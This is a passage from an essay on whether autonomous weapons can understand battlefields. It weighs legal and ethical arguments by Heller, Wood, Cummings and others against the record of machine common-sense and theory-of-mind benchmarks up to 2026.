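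Cummings also worries that neural networks can give different outputs for the same input. In language models, much of this variation comes from picking each token partly at random, and engineers can make the software always pick the most likely one. But a weapon that made the same mistake every time would be no safer. It matters more whether a small change in the scene, such as a shadow across a child's face, could unexpectedly change the output.

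Engineers discover many faults only after a system has left the laboratory, which is a difficulty for any moratorium. Cummings accepts this, and doubts that simulation alone could ever make generative AI ready for weapons. Cummings proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, together with physical test ranges that would expose machines to rare and confusing situations under controlled conditions. Cummings repeats the call for test ranges in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, which draws on the record of self-driving cars.

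### How much reliability would be enough?

Anyone who objects that machines are unreliable has to give up that objection if measurements show the machines are reliable enough. Amodei's offer to work on reliability is consistent with this, and so is the condition Cummings attaches to the moratorium. Sharkey and Suchman are only partly committed to it. Good enough results would answer their doubts about distinction, but they also object that nobody can hold a robot accountable, and they don't think frequent human failures justify automating these decisions.

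None of them says what error rate would be acceptable in a weapon that chooses human targets, and neither does Boulanin. The US Department of Defense's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but that aim sets no threshold. The closest figure is from Craig Martell, then the department's head of AI, who said, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, that a chatbot advising personnel on how to use new battlefield technology had better be right 99.999% of the time. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which takes up Cummings's argument, considers settings where the acceptable failure rate is "effectively zero". Soldiers don't meet that standard, as the misidentifications in Afghanistan show.

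Accuracy that sounds high can still be far too low. Suppose a weapon watches 1,000 people in a town, ten of whom are fighters. It correctly marks nine of the fighters, but also marks 1% of the 990 civilians, or about ten people. It has judged about 99% of people correctly, yet more than half of those it marks are civilians. If it wrongly marked only one civilian in 100,000, then across many such towns it would mark about one civilian for every 900 fighters.

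Showing that a weapon is that reliable would take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it wrongly marks fewer than one civilian in 100,000, testers would need to show it about 300,000 independently chosen civilians without a mistake. The result would apply only to scenes like those in the test. Boulanin also wants developers to validate a weapon again after every significant update, which might mean repeating much of this work.

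Testers also need to know the right answers. They can stage scenes in which they know who is a civilian, but no staged scene can establish how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge or killing a sniper would justify. For the hard proportionality problem, they could measure how often a machine agrees with experienced commanders, but a machine that always agreed with them would also repeat their mistakes.

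## The views that machines can match soldiers, or need not understand at all

Critics who call machines unreliable have not said how many mistakes they would accept. But the law professor Kevin Jon Heller proposes the record of real soldiers as the standard, so that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat once the weapon would follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do.

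A separate reply is that the law of war seldom requires a weapon to understand the people in front of it. Heller uses both this argument and the comparison with soldiers, but either could fail without the other. If machines turned out to be much worse than soldiers at recognising civilians, the comparison would count against them, but a commander could still lawfully use such a machine where there were no civilians.

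### Real soldiers as the standard

Heller thinks critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and doesn't let fear or anger affect decisions. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argues that a soldier would recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

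Heller concedes part of this. A person is better able to see that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother's words don't reveal it. But Heller then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. This soldier still has the human ability to recognise play, but he may well shoot before he uses it.

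Several of the experiments that Heller cites test how well people tell guns from harmless objects. Joshua Correll and colleagues gave participants brief glimpses of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or a wallet, and asked them to decide as quickly as possible whether to shoot. Participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from harmless objects equally well whatever the man's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In a similar experiment by Kevin Fleming and colleagues, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole had students hold a gun or a ball while identifying objects in pictures, and those holding a gun, as soldiers on patrol nearly always are, were more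 likely to see guns.

Other studies measured the effects of strain:

- **Sleep.** In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.
- **Mental fatigue.** After 49 minutes of demanding mental work, soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake.
- **Anxiety.** Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues asked police officers to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. Anxiety almost doubled the officers' mistakes, to nearly 20%.
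- **Stress.** Experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep and extreme weather. Their mental performance fell by more than it would have from drunkenness.

Real disasters fit the same pattern. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the operators had come to expect a suicide attack from a car of that model. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Training might reduce such errors, but the known methods mostly teach people to stop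 and analyse, which soldiers under fire often have no time to do.

The evidence strongly suggests that soldiers often fail to use the understanding they have. It doesn't show how often they make mistakes in battle, because experimenters who want to study errors choose brief glimpses and ambiguous objects. It also doesn't show that machines would do better, since none of these experiments included a machine.

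### Sickles and building supplies

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, propose comparing machines with soldiers one legal rule at a time. For each rule, researchers would list the mental tasks needed to follow it, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, and estimate how much both could improve. They could then identify the kinds of combat in which each would do better. The article illustrates the idea with two scenes.

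In one example, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is for civilian building and not, say, ammunition. The last is much harder to recognise than the others. Cement for a school looks the same as cement for a bunker, so the answer may depend on where the truck came from and who is waiting for it.

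The other scene is the real attack, described earlier, in which American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass for armed men. The tasks here are to recognize that the clothes are not a uniform, that nobody is wearing the badge of an armed group, that the people are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and that the sickles are not rifles. The soldiers expected an attack because there had been others in the area, and they took the girls for men because the girls were carrying grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them. They killed one girl and injured four others, all aged six to seventeen.

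Trabucco and Heller expect machines to do better eventually in both scenes, because a machine doesn't tire, can do several tasks at once, and would not treat people as hostile just because it is in enemy territory. The last advantage is doubtful. A machine that had learned to use headscarves as a sign of women could have made the same mistake about the girls, and one trained mainly on pictures of fighters from that district might be more likely to classify people there as fighters. The chance of error also grows with the number of tasks. If a machine had a 95% chance of getting each of the four tasks right, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 81% of the time.

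The article describes its comparison as impressionistic, but shows why it is worth making. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that the United States lost, so soldiers evidently find it hard to recognise even their own side's vehicles in battle.

According to Trabucco and Heller, Arkin argued in 2013 that robots would feel no fear or anger, would have better sensors, and could wait for more information even at the risk of their own destruction.

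### Can one compare them at all?

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the reply mentioned earlier, Schwarz and Renic defend critics by arguing that lawmakers designed the law of war for fallible human beings. They also object to scoring soldiers and machines on the same scale. They write that a machine cannot "understand human contexts", has no experiences of its own to draw on, and has no conception of the value of life.

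In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers choose a place to shoot at rather than particular people. Heller uses the practice to argue that killing without knowing exactly who will be hit is nothing new. Schwarz and Renic answer that such soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person. Most surely do, but their understanding protects whoever is hiding there only if it sometimes stops them from shooting. Researchers could try to find out how often it does.

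Schwarz and Renic also challenge Heller on the facts. Heller's 2023 article cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and a security scanner that identified some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Both figures come from the companies' own material, and the scanner was designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Recognising people's actions is harder than recognising the objects they hold, partly because violent and harmless movements can look alike.

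Schwarz and Renic also worry about speed. People checking targets suggested by AI can approve as many as 80 an hour, and the two think militaries value these systems mainly for speed and volume. If they are right, better accuracy might not mean fewer deaths. An army that halved its error rate but tripled its strikes would make 50% more mistakes. All of those strikes could still meet Heller's standard, because it compares how well soldiers and machines follow the law, not how often they attack.

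Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that companies exaggerate and that nobody can know what these weapons will do in ten years. But Heller calls the standard "strictly relational", so a state that wants to use a machine has to show that it would do at least as well as soldiers in that kind of combat, not that it would be perfect. Heller thinks machines may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but may take decades to meet it in close fighting in crowded cities, or may never do so. This is more cautious than the 2023 article, which called it "only a matter of time" before machines followed the law better than soldiers.

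Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, points out that a machine's accuracy on one set of data may not carry over to new circumstances. Heller replies that soldiers also meet situations their training did not cover, and that machines can practise in far more situations because they don't need to eat or sleep. But soldiers also rely on things they learned long before they enlisted, such as what brooms are for and how children play. Language and vision-language models may give a machine some equivalent of that background, and this is where progress in common sense matters most to Heller's argument.

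Schwarz and Renic accused Heller of reading the law in a way that favours machines. Heller answers that the law has a "machine logic". Its categories, such as combatant and civilian, or fighting and surrendering, depend mostly on what an observer can see, so that soldiers can apply them without complicated judgments about other people's intentions. This argument is persuasive for uniforms and tanks but much less so for proportionality. In 2023 Heller accepted that judging whether civilian harm was excessive would be particularly hard for machines, but doubted that soldiers were any better at it.

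Heller also claims that this position could be proved wrong and that the critics' position could not. Neither claim seems quite right. Researchers can test whether a particular weapon does as well as soldiers, but no failure could refute a prediction that machines will do so "one day", because it has no deadline. Schwarz and Renic call it an open question whether more data and better hardware will solve the technical problems, so this part of their case could turn out to be wrong. No test could refute their claim that machines cannot understand what killing means. Heller responds that rejecting machines on that ground would be ethically problematic if they killed fewer civilians. The two sides disagree here about whether anything besides the number of victims matters, and better machines cannot settle that.

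### What the law requires of a weapon

The other reply is based on the law. Heller argues that a person's intentions usually do not decide whether they are a lawful target. Soldiers in enemy uniform are generally lawful targets whatever they are thinking, and so is a civilian delivering ammunition to the front line. The ICRC's example of the civilian who steals weapons from a base is harder for Heller, because the theft may look the same whether the thief wants money or to help the enemy.

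Schmitt and Thurnher, replying to Human Rights Watch in 2013, accused critics of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Their example is the inaccurate Scud missile, which Iraq unlawfully fired at cities in the Gulf War but which an army could lawfully fire at troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert. They add that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons with human operators. Human operators sometimes misidentify targets even at close range. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew past two American helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and shot them down.

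The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) develops this argument further in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, pointing out that rifles and bombs cannot tell soldiers from civilians either, and nobody thinks they have to. The rule of distinction governs attacks and the people who carry them out. A weapon's limitations restrict where commanders may use it. For example, some anti-tank weapons may mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks, so a commander has to find out whether any construction vehicles are nearby and, if so, whether the risk to their drivers is acceptable.

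Wood thinks that choosing targets in a war between uniformed armies is largely a matter of recognising objects such as tanks, bunkers and combat dress, and that even surrender is shown by visible signals. The wounded are harder to recognise, but the law takes account of what an attacker could reasonably know. A soldier clearing a trench may hear a wounded enemy screaming, while the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. Wood would judge autonomous weapons the same way, by their sensors and their distance from the fighting.

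Wood argues that a weapon's limitations reduce the number of missions on which it is lawful and do not excuse its user, so an army is not rewarded for buying drones with poor cameras. The argument therefore still relies on understanding, but the commander's rather than the weapon's. The commander must know what the weapon does badly and who is likely to be in its way.

### The command centre

Wood tests this position on an imaginary enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians too, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen people work in the offices next door. The centre is so important that, Wood supposes, destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has two weapons:

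- A precision-guided bomb would destroy the building and kill everyone in it, with a small risk to the people next door.
- A small armed drone recognises combat dress very reliably, but is less reliable at recognising weapons in people's hands. It would probably kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

The commander knows all this in advance. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, because in both cases the commander is attacking the command centre and accepting that some civilians will die. The drone is not an agent, so it cannot break the law by attacking a cleaner. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, so Wood thinks choosing the bomb would normally be illegal.

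The cleaner's death by drone still seems different, because the drone singles her out and shoots her, whereas the bomb would kill her because she was near soldiers. Suppose the commander sent a soldier who was known to shoot anyone holding a mop. Saying afterwards that the building was the real target would sound hollow. But if the only alternative were the bomb, sending that soldier would still be better, since everyone he killed would have died anyway. The commander's main fault seems to be not looking for a safer method.

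The example is open to this criticism. The drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, so its unreliable weapon recognition only adds civilian deaths. The duty to take precautions would require the commander to switch that function off if possible. Wood also says that an autonomous weapon arguably needs some way to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless its user can protect them by other means, such as limiting it to a single strike. The example mentions no such safeguard for soldiers who are wounded or surrender while the drone moves through the building.

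The argument also depends on the building itself being a lawful target. If the same drone searched a crowded market for fighters, there would be no command centre to attack, and each person it selected would be a separate target. A commander who knew it would select several shoppers by mistake could hardly call their deaths incidental to an attack on something else. Schmitt and Thurnher are stricter about such weapons than Wood's general argument might suggest. They say an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in cities is unlawful in itself unless it can distinguish civilians from combatants, but they don't say how well it must do so.

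So knowingly sending the drone is different from aiming at civilians. In the command centre case, if there really is no safer option, it is close to accepting incidental deaths. Wood notes that some scholars would object even to the bomb, because the attacker knows that civilians will die. Wood rejects this view because it would give armies a reason to put headquarters among hostages.

### Fighters who carry no weapon

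Wood's argument is weaker where fighters do not wear uniforms. Wood would have a machine hold fire there until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. Often it could check whether the person is armed and pointing the weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects.

But Wood concedes that this would miss many people who may be lawful targets. Lookouts, people directing mortar fire by mobile phone, porters carrying supplies to fighting units and people laying roadside bombs may not be holding a weapon. A cautious machine would treat them as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence that they weren't, in line with the legal rule on doubt. It would have spared the girl with the goats who reported on Scharre's team, though only because it couldn't tell what she was doing. It might also do nothing while a man buried a bomb. An army losing soldiers to such bombs would want a less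 cautious machine, and that machine would have to work out what people were doing and why.

The two checks can also wrongly identify an innocent person as a target. A child who points a realistic toy gun at a soldier appears to meet both conditions. Wood thinks a machine that relied on these signs would be unlikely to attack protected people, but the toy gun is the case in which Heller admits that human understanding matters. Better common sense could help a machine with both the toy gun and the buried bomb. Wood's argument doesn't depend on such progress, but progress could let commanders lawfully use autonomous weapons in more places.

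The table shows what each view would accept as an answer to the understanding objection.

| View | What would answer the objection | Would better machine common sense help? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot have moral judgment or act for the right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | Nothing, though far fewer mistakes than soldiers make could outweigh it | Only by reducing mistakes |
| The law depends on human judgment (ICRC, Schwarz and Renic) | No test result, because a person has to make the judgment | Not with this part of their case |
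| Machines are not reliable enough yet (Amodei, Cummings) | Evidence of reliability or, for Cummings, errors that researchers can predict | Yes, if it makes behaviour more reliable or errors more predictable |
| Real soldiers are the standard (Heller) | Following the law at least as well as soldiers in the same kind of combat | Yes, especially in close fighting among civilians |
| The law governs attacks, not weapons (Wood) | A commander who knows the weapon's limitations and uses it only where the attack is lawful | Not essential, but it could make more uses lawful |

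## How machines came to pass tests of common sense

Amodei's complaint about reliability and Heller's comparison with soldiers both leave room for machines to improve. Progress in common-sense reasoning bears most directly on the objection that autonomous weapons cannot understand a battlefield. Researchers have mostly measured this reasoning with short written questions that almost any adult can answer.

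Machines did badly on such questions for decades. In 2018, DARPA, the US military's research agency, still regarded common sense as something AI lacked. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, gives the example "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York." Readers know that the speaker was flying, because canyons don't fly. Gunning thought such knowledge was so hard to put into a machine because people rarely write it down.

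### What the questions are like

The best-known test uses pronoun puzzles. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and the two sentences are otherwise identical, so a program that relied only on which words tend to occur together should do no better than chance. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of these pairs in 2011 as the Winograd Schema Challenge. Experts wrote its puzzles, fewer than 300 in all. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar puzzles written by paid online workers.

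PIQA tests everyday physics. One question is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with an empty water bottle. The two choices are to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, or to press it against the yolk and keep pushing. Only the first method creates suction.

HellaSwag tests whether a machine can tell what is likely to happen next. In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The machine must choose among four endings. The right one is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. In one of the wrong ones, she gets into a bathtub with the dog.

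Social IQa covers social situations. In one question, Alex has spilled freshly cooked food all over the floor, and the test-taker must choose whether Alex will now want to taste it, mop it up or run around in it.

False-belief stories come from child psychology. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. Saying what Sam thinks is in the bag requires separating Sam's belief from the facts, which most children can do from about age four or five.

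### From chance to saturation

Guessing gets half of the Winograd puzzles right. The first system to do better on the original set scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). It searched the web for similar sentences. A year later, the language model RoBERTa reached 90.1%, close to the human score. Researchers had first trained RoBERTa on tens of thousands of WinoGrande puzzles, practice that people don't need.

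Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, accept that machines have beaten the test. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop it, and a third, Gary Marcus, is a prominent critic of language models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the machines' success.

Scores on the other multiple-choice tests rose similarly. In the table, BERT is an early language model from Google, and UNICORN is a model Nicholas Lourie and colleagues trained jointly on six common-sense tests.

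| Test | Chance | Early score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79.1% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) | 94% |
| PIQA | 50% | 77% (RoBERTa, 2019) | 90.1% (UNICORN, 2021) | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% (BERT, 2019) | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) | 95.6% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 64.5% (BERT, 2019) | 83.2% (UNICORN, 2021) | 84.4% |

The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, each based on a story. A model solved a task only if it got eight versions of the story right, including some in which the character's belief was true. Models from before late 2022 solved almost none. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4, in June 2023, solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

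These tests are now saturated, meaning that the best models do about as well as people and the tests can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Developers have mostly stopped reporting results on them for their leading models.

### DARPA's programme

Gunning's paper prepared the way for Machine Common Sense, a DARPA research programme that tried to give machines common sense in two ways. One was to build systems that learn from experience as infants do, aiming for the abilities of an 18-month-old. The other was to build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) links the second approach to existing knowledge graphs, databases of facts such as "a knife is used for cutting".

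The tests for the first route came from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Machines were given simulated scenes in which, for example, an object rolled behind a screen and never came out, and had to rate how plausible each was. Other scenes tested the understanding of goals by showing a shape that moved repeatedly to one of two objects before the objects changed places. Gala Stojnić and colleagues reported in 2023 that 11-month-old babies expect the shape to move to the same object in its new place, while the neural networks they tested did not predict this. DARPA's 2022 progress report was mostly about robots. After training in simulation, a four-legged robot could adjust to unfamiliar ground and a two-legged one could carry a shifting load.

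The Allen Institute for AI supplied written tests for the second route, including PIQA, HellaSwag and Social IQa. Machines soon did well on these, but much of the gain came from outside the programme. GPT-4, for example, was a larger network trained on more text, not a common-sense project. The infant route made less progress on its own tests, but it is closer to what a weapon needs, since a weapon has to follow objects and people as they move.

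### Leaked questions and giveaway wording

A high score can mislead if the test questions were in the model's training text. Developers copy that text from the web, where people also post tests and discuss the answers. OpenAI reported in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, that it had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug in the filter let some through and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers later found 132 Winograd puzzles in the training text, nearly half of the set. They also flagged 29% of the PIQA questions, because PIQA's writers had borrowed from web pages that were in the training text.

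When the researchers left out the flagged questions, GPT-3's scores on both tests fell by only about three percentage points. Memorization therefore probably explained little of its success. But the researchers had searched for matching runs of words, so they would have missed paraphrased puzzles.

A test score can also mislead if a puzzle's wording gives the answer away. Levesque warned against puzzles such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic", in which "they" must be the pills because women cannot be carcinogenic. Sakaguchi and colleagues found subtler cases among the puzzles their volunteers wrote. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A program can get this right by matching two positive words, "loves" and "exciting", without knowing anything about monkeys. The team used an algorithm to find and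 remove many such puzzles.

HellaSwag has a worse problem of this kind. Testers usually calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four endings as a continuation of the story, and count the most probable one as its answer. People wrote the correct endings, but a language model generated the wrong ones, and some of those are clumsy or ungrammatical. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how Chizhov and colleagues exposed the problem in 2025 by replacing the story with irrelevant text. Even with meaningless Latin filler text, more than 65% of the models' answers stayed the same. The models were evidently choosing many endings for their wording rather than their fit with the story. Chizhov and colleagues then made a cleaner version of the test, called GoldenSwag.

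### Harder tests in 2026

Researchers have since written questions meant to mislead models. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. In one, Beth puts several ice cubes into a frying pan each minute while an egg is frying in it, and the model must say how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the question looks like arithmetic. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs of the test, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page.

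On SimpleBench, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the models with 76.4%, still below the human average. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists scores as of 8 September: 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The top Gemini model on that list, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 82.4%. SimpleBench's site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model. But each of the nine people answered only 25 questions, so the human average has a margin of error of at least five points, and it is safer to say that the best models do about as well as people on this test.

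Other tests have found weaknesses. In March 2026, before the GPT-6 and Fable 5 models came out, the best of eight leading models scored 80.3% on *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy. In the hardest categories, the models averaged about 40%.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) concerns models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models often did worse where everyday reasoning departs from formal logic. Suppose a soldier shouts, "If you drop the rifle, we won't shoot." Anyone would understand that the soldiers may shoot if the rifle isn't dropped, although the sentence doesn't literally say so. A model that kept to strict logic would miss the threat. Prompt instructions gave the researchers only limited control over how the models reasoned.

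The newest models have also taken a test of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper of 24 November, presents 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The exam includes counting, arithmetic and many questions about pictures, and only 16 of its questions come under common-sense and physical reasoning. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four attempts.

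*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%, while human raters averaged 90.8%. Under the stricter rule, Astra got credit for 92.4% of the groups, Gemini 4 Carbon for 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%. These figures partly reflect how the questions were chosen, since the researchers kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that scores also change with the computing effort a model spends on each answer.

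Astra's two scores also imply that its mistakes are concentrated in a few groups of questions. If the mistakes were spread randomly, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, and Astra did so much more often. This is encouraging for Cummings, who wants to know which conditions make errors likely. Testers who find one of these weak spots can examine it, but an enemy could also find and exploit it.

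### What the progress has refuted

Some confident predictions have turned out to be wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a podcast interview that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained anything so obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 could answer a question about this correctly. Levesque's puzzles had also seemed to need knowledge and reasoning that statistics about words could not supply, but after eight years machines could solve them.

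People who object that autonomous weapons cannot understand a battlefield can no longer argue that machines are unable to answer everyday questions about objects and people, or that programmers would first have to write down all the necessary facts.

But none of these written tests involves looking at anything. Suppose someone turned Ramos's scene into a test question: "A child is crouching beside freshly dug earth with a wire in one hand, and the neighbours have all gone indoors. What is the child probably doing?" Whoever wrote the question would already have done most of the interpretation by noticing the earth, the wire and the empty street, recognising what they were, and leaving out the many other things in view that didn't matter. A weapon would have to do all of that from its own sensors before it could reason about what the child was doing.

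## Whether passing the tests shows understanding

A model may correctly answer a question about a mislabelled bag because it works out what someone reading the label would believe, or because its training text included many stories in which people believe false labels. Researchers can't tell which from an ordinary test score, so they alter the question until it looks almost the same but has a different answer. Philosophers also doubt whether a model trained on words has any connection to the things the words stand for, however many questions it gets right.

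### Stories with one detail changed

Kosinski's first results, in early 2023, suggested that GPT-3.5 could handle false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details in two of the stories. One was the story described earlier about Sam and the mislabelled bag of popcorn, in which Sam should believe that the bag contains chocolate. In the altered versions she should not, but GPT-3.5 continued the story as if she did.

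| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The usual question is where John thinks the cat is. Ullman asked instead where Mark thinks it is, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

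Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Replying in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski points out that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks. His later tests also included stories in which the character's belief was true, and GPT-4 still solved most of the tasks. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that these controls exclude simple shortcuts, but think the models might still have learned only which details tend to go together.

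Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that GPT-4 also had trouble with transparent containers, answering only about 20% of such questions correctly. They added one phrase at a time to find out which step it was missing. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Saying that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Saying instead that she recognised the label gave a score of only 27%.

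GPT-4 could evidently use the fact that someone had recognised the contents, but it didn't infer this from her looking at them. That inference is common sense so basic that storytellers leave it out.

The same inference can matter in war. Suppose a driver is delivering crates marked "flour" that hold mortar shells. He may not know he is supplying fighters if the crates are sealed, but he almost certainly knows if the lids are off. A model that relied on the label would judge him the same way in both cases.

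### How people and newer models do

Altered questions count against machines only if people can answer them. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people tested also failed on half of them. People, too, may follow a familiar script or forget that a box is transparent. Even on ordinary false-belief questions, people got only 83% right in an experiment by Sean Trott and colleagues, which *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison.

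Newer models do much better, especially when they work through a problem before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because models might have trained on the published stories. On ten questions about false labels and trusted reports, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini scored between 85% and 100%. Claude scored 100% with its reasoning mode on and 70% with it off.

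The same models failed almost completely on four questions about objects that someone had moved but left in plain view. In one story, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see the flower on returning. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But the question is slightly unfair, since Adu might walk towards the chest before noticing the suitcase.

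Riddles show a clearer difference between models and people. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 such riddles, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. When a model could recite more of a riddle from memory, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, so memory probably caused some of the mistakes.

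But these models answered without a reasoning mode, which had made a large difference to Claude's results in the experiment by de Haan and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across both kinds of riddle even without it, so the weakness doesn't affect all language models equally.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the answers connected them with the frame problem, because the chatbots had overlooked a relevant but unstated fact.

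A chatbot that always recommends driving would get this question right without taking the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry. The table gives results for four of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions.

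| | Right when the requirement applied | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| People | 96% | 90% |

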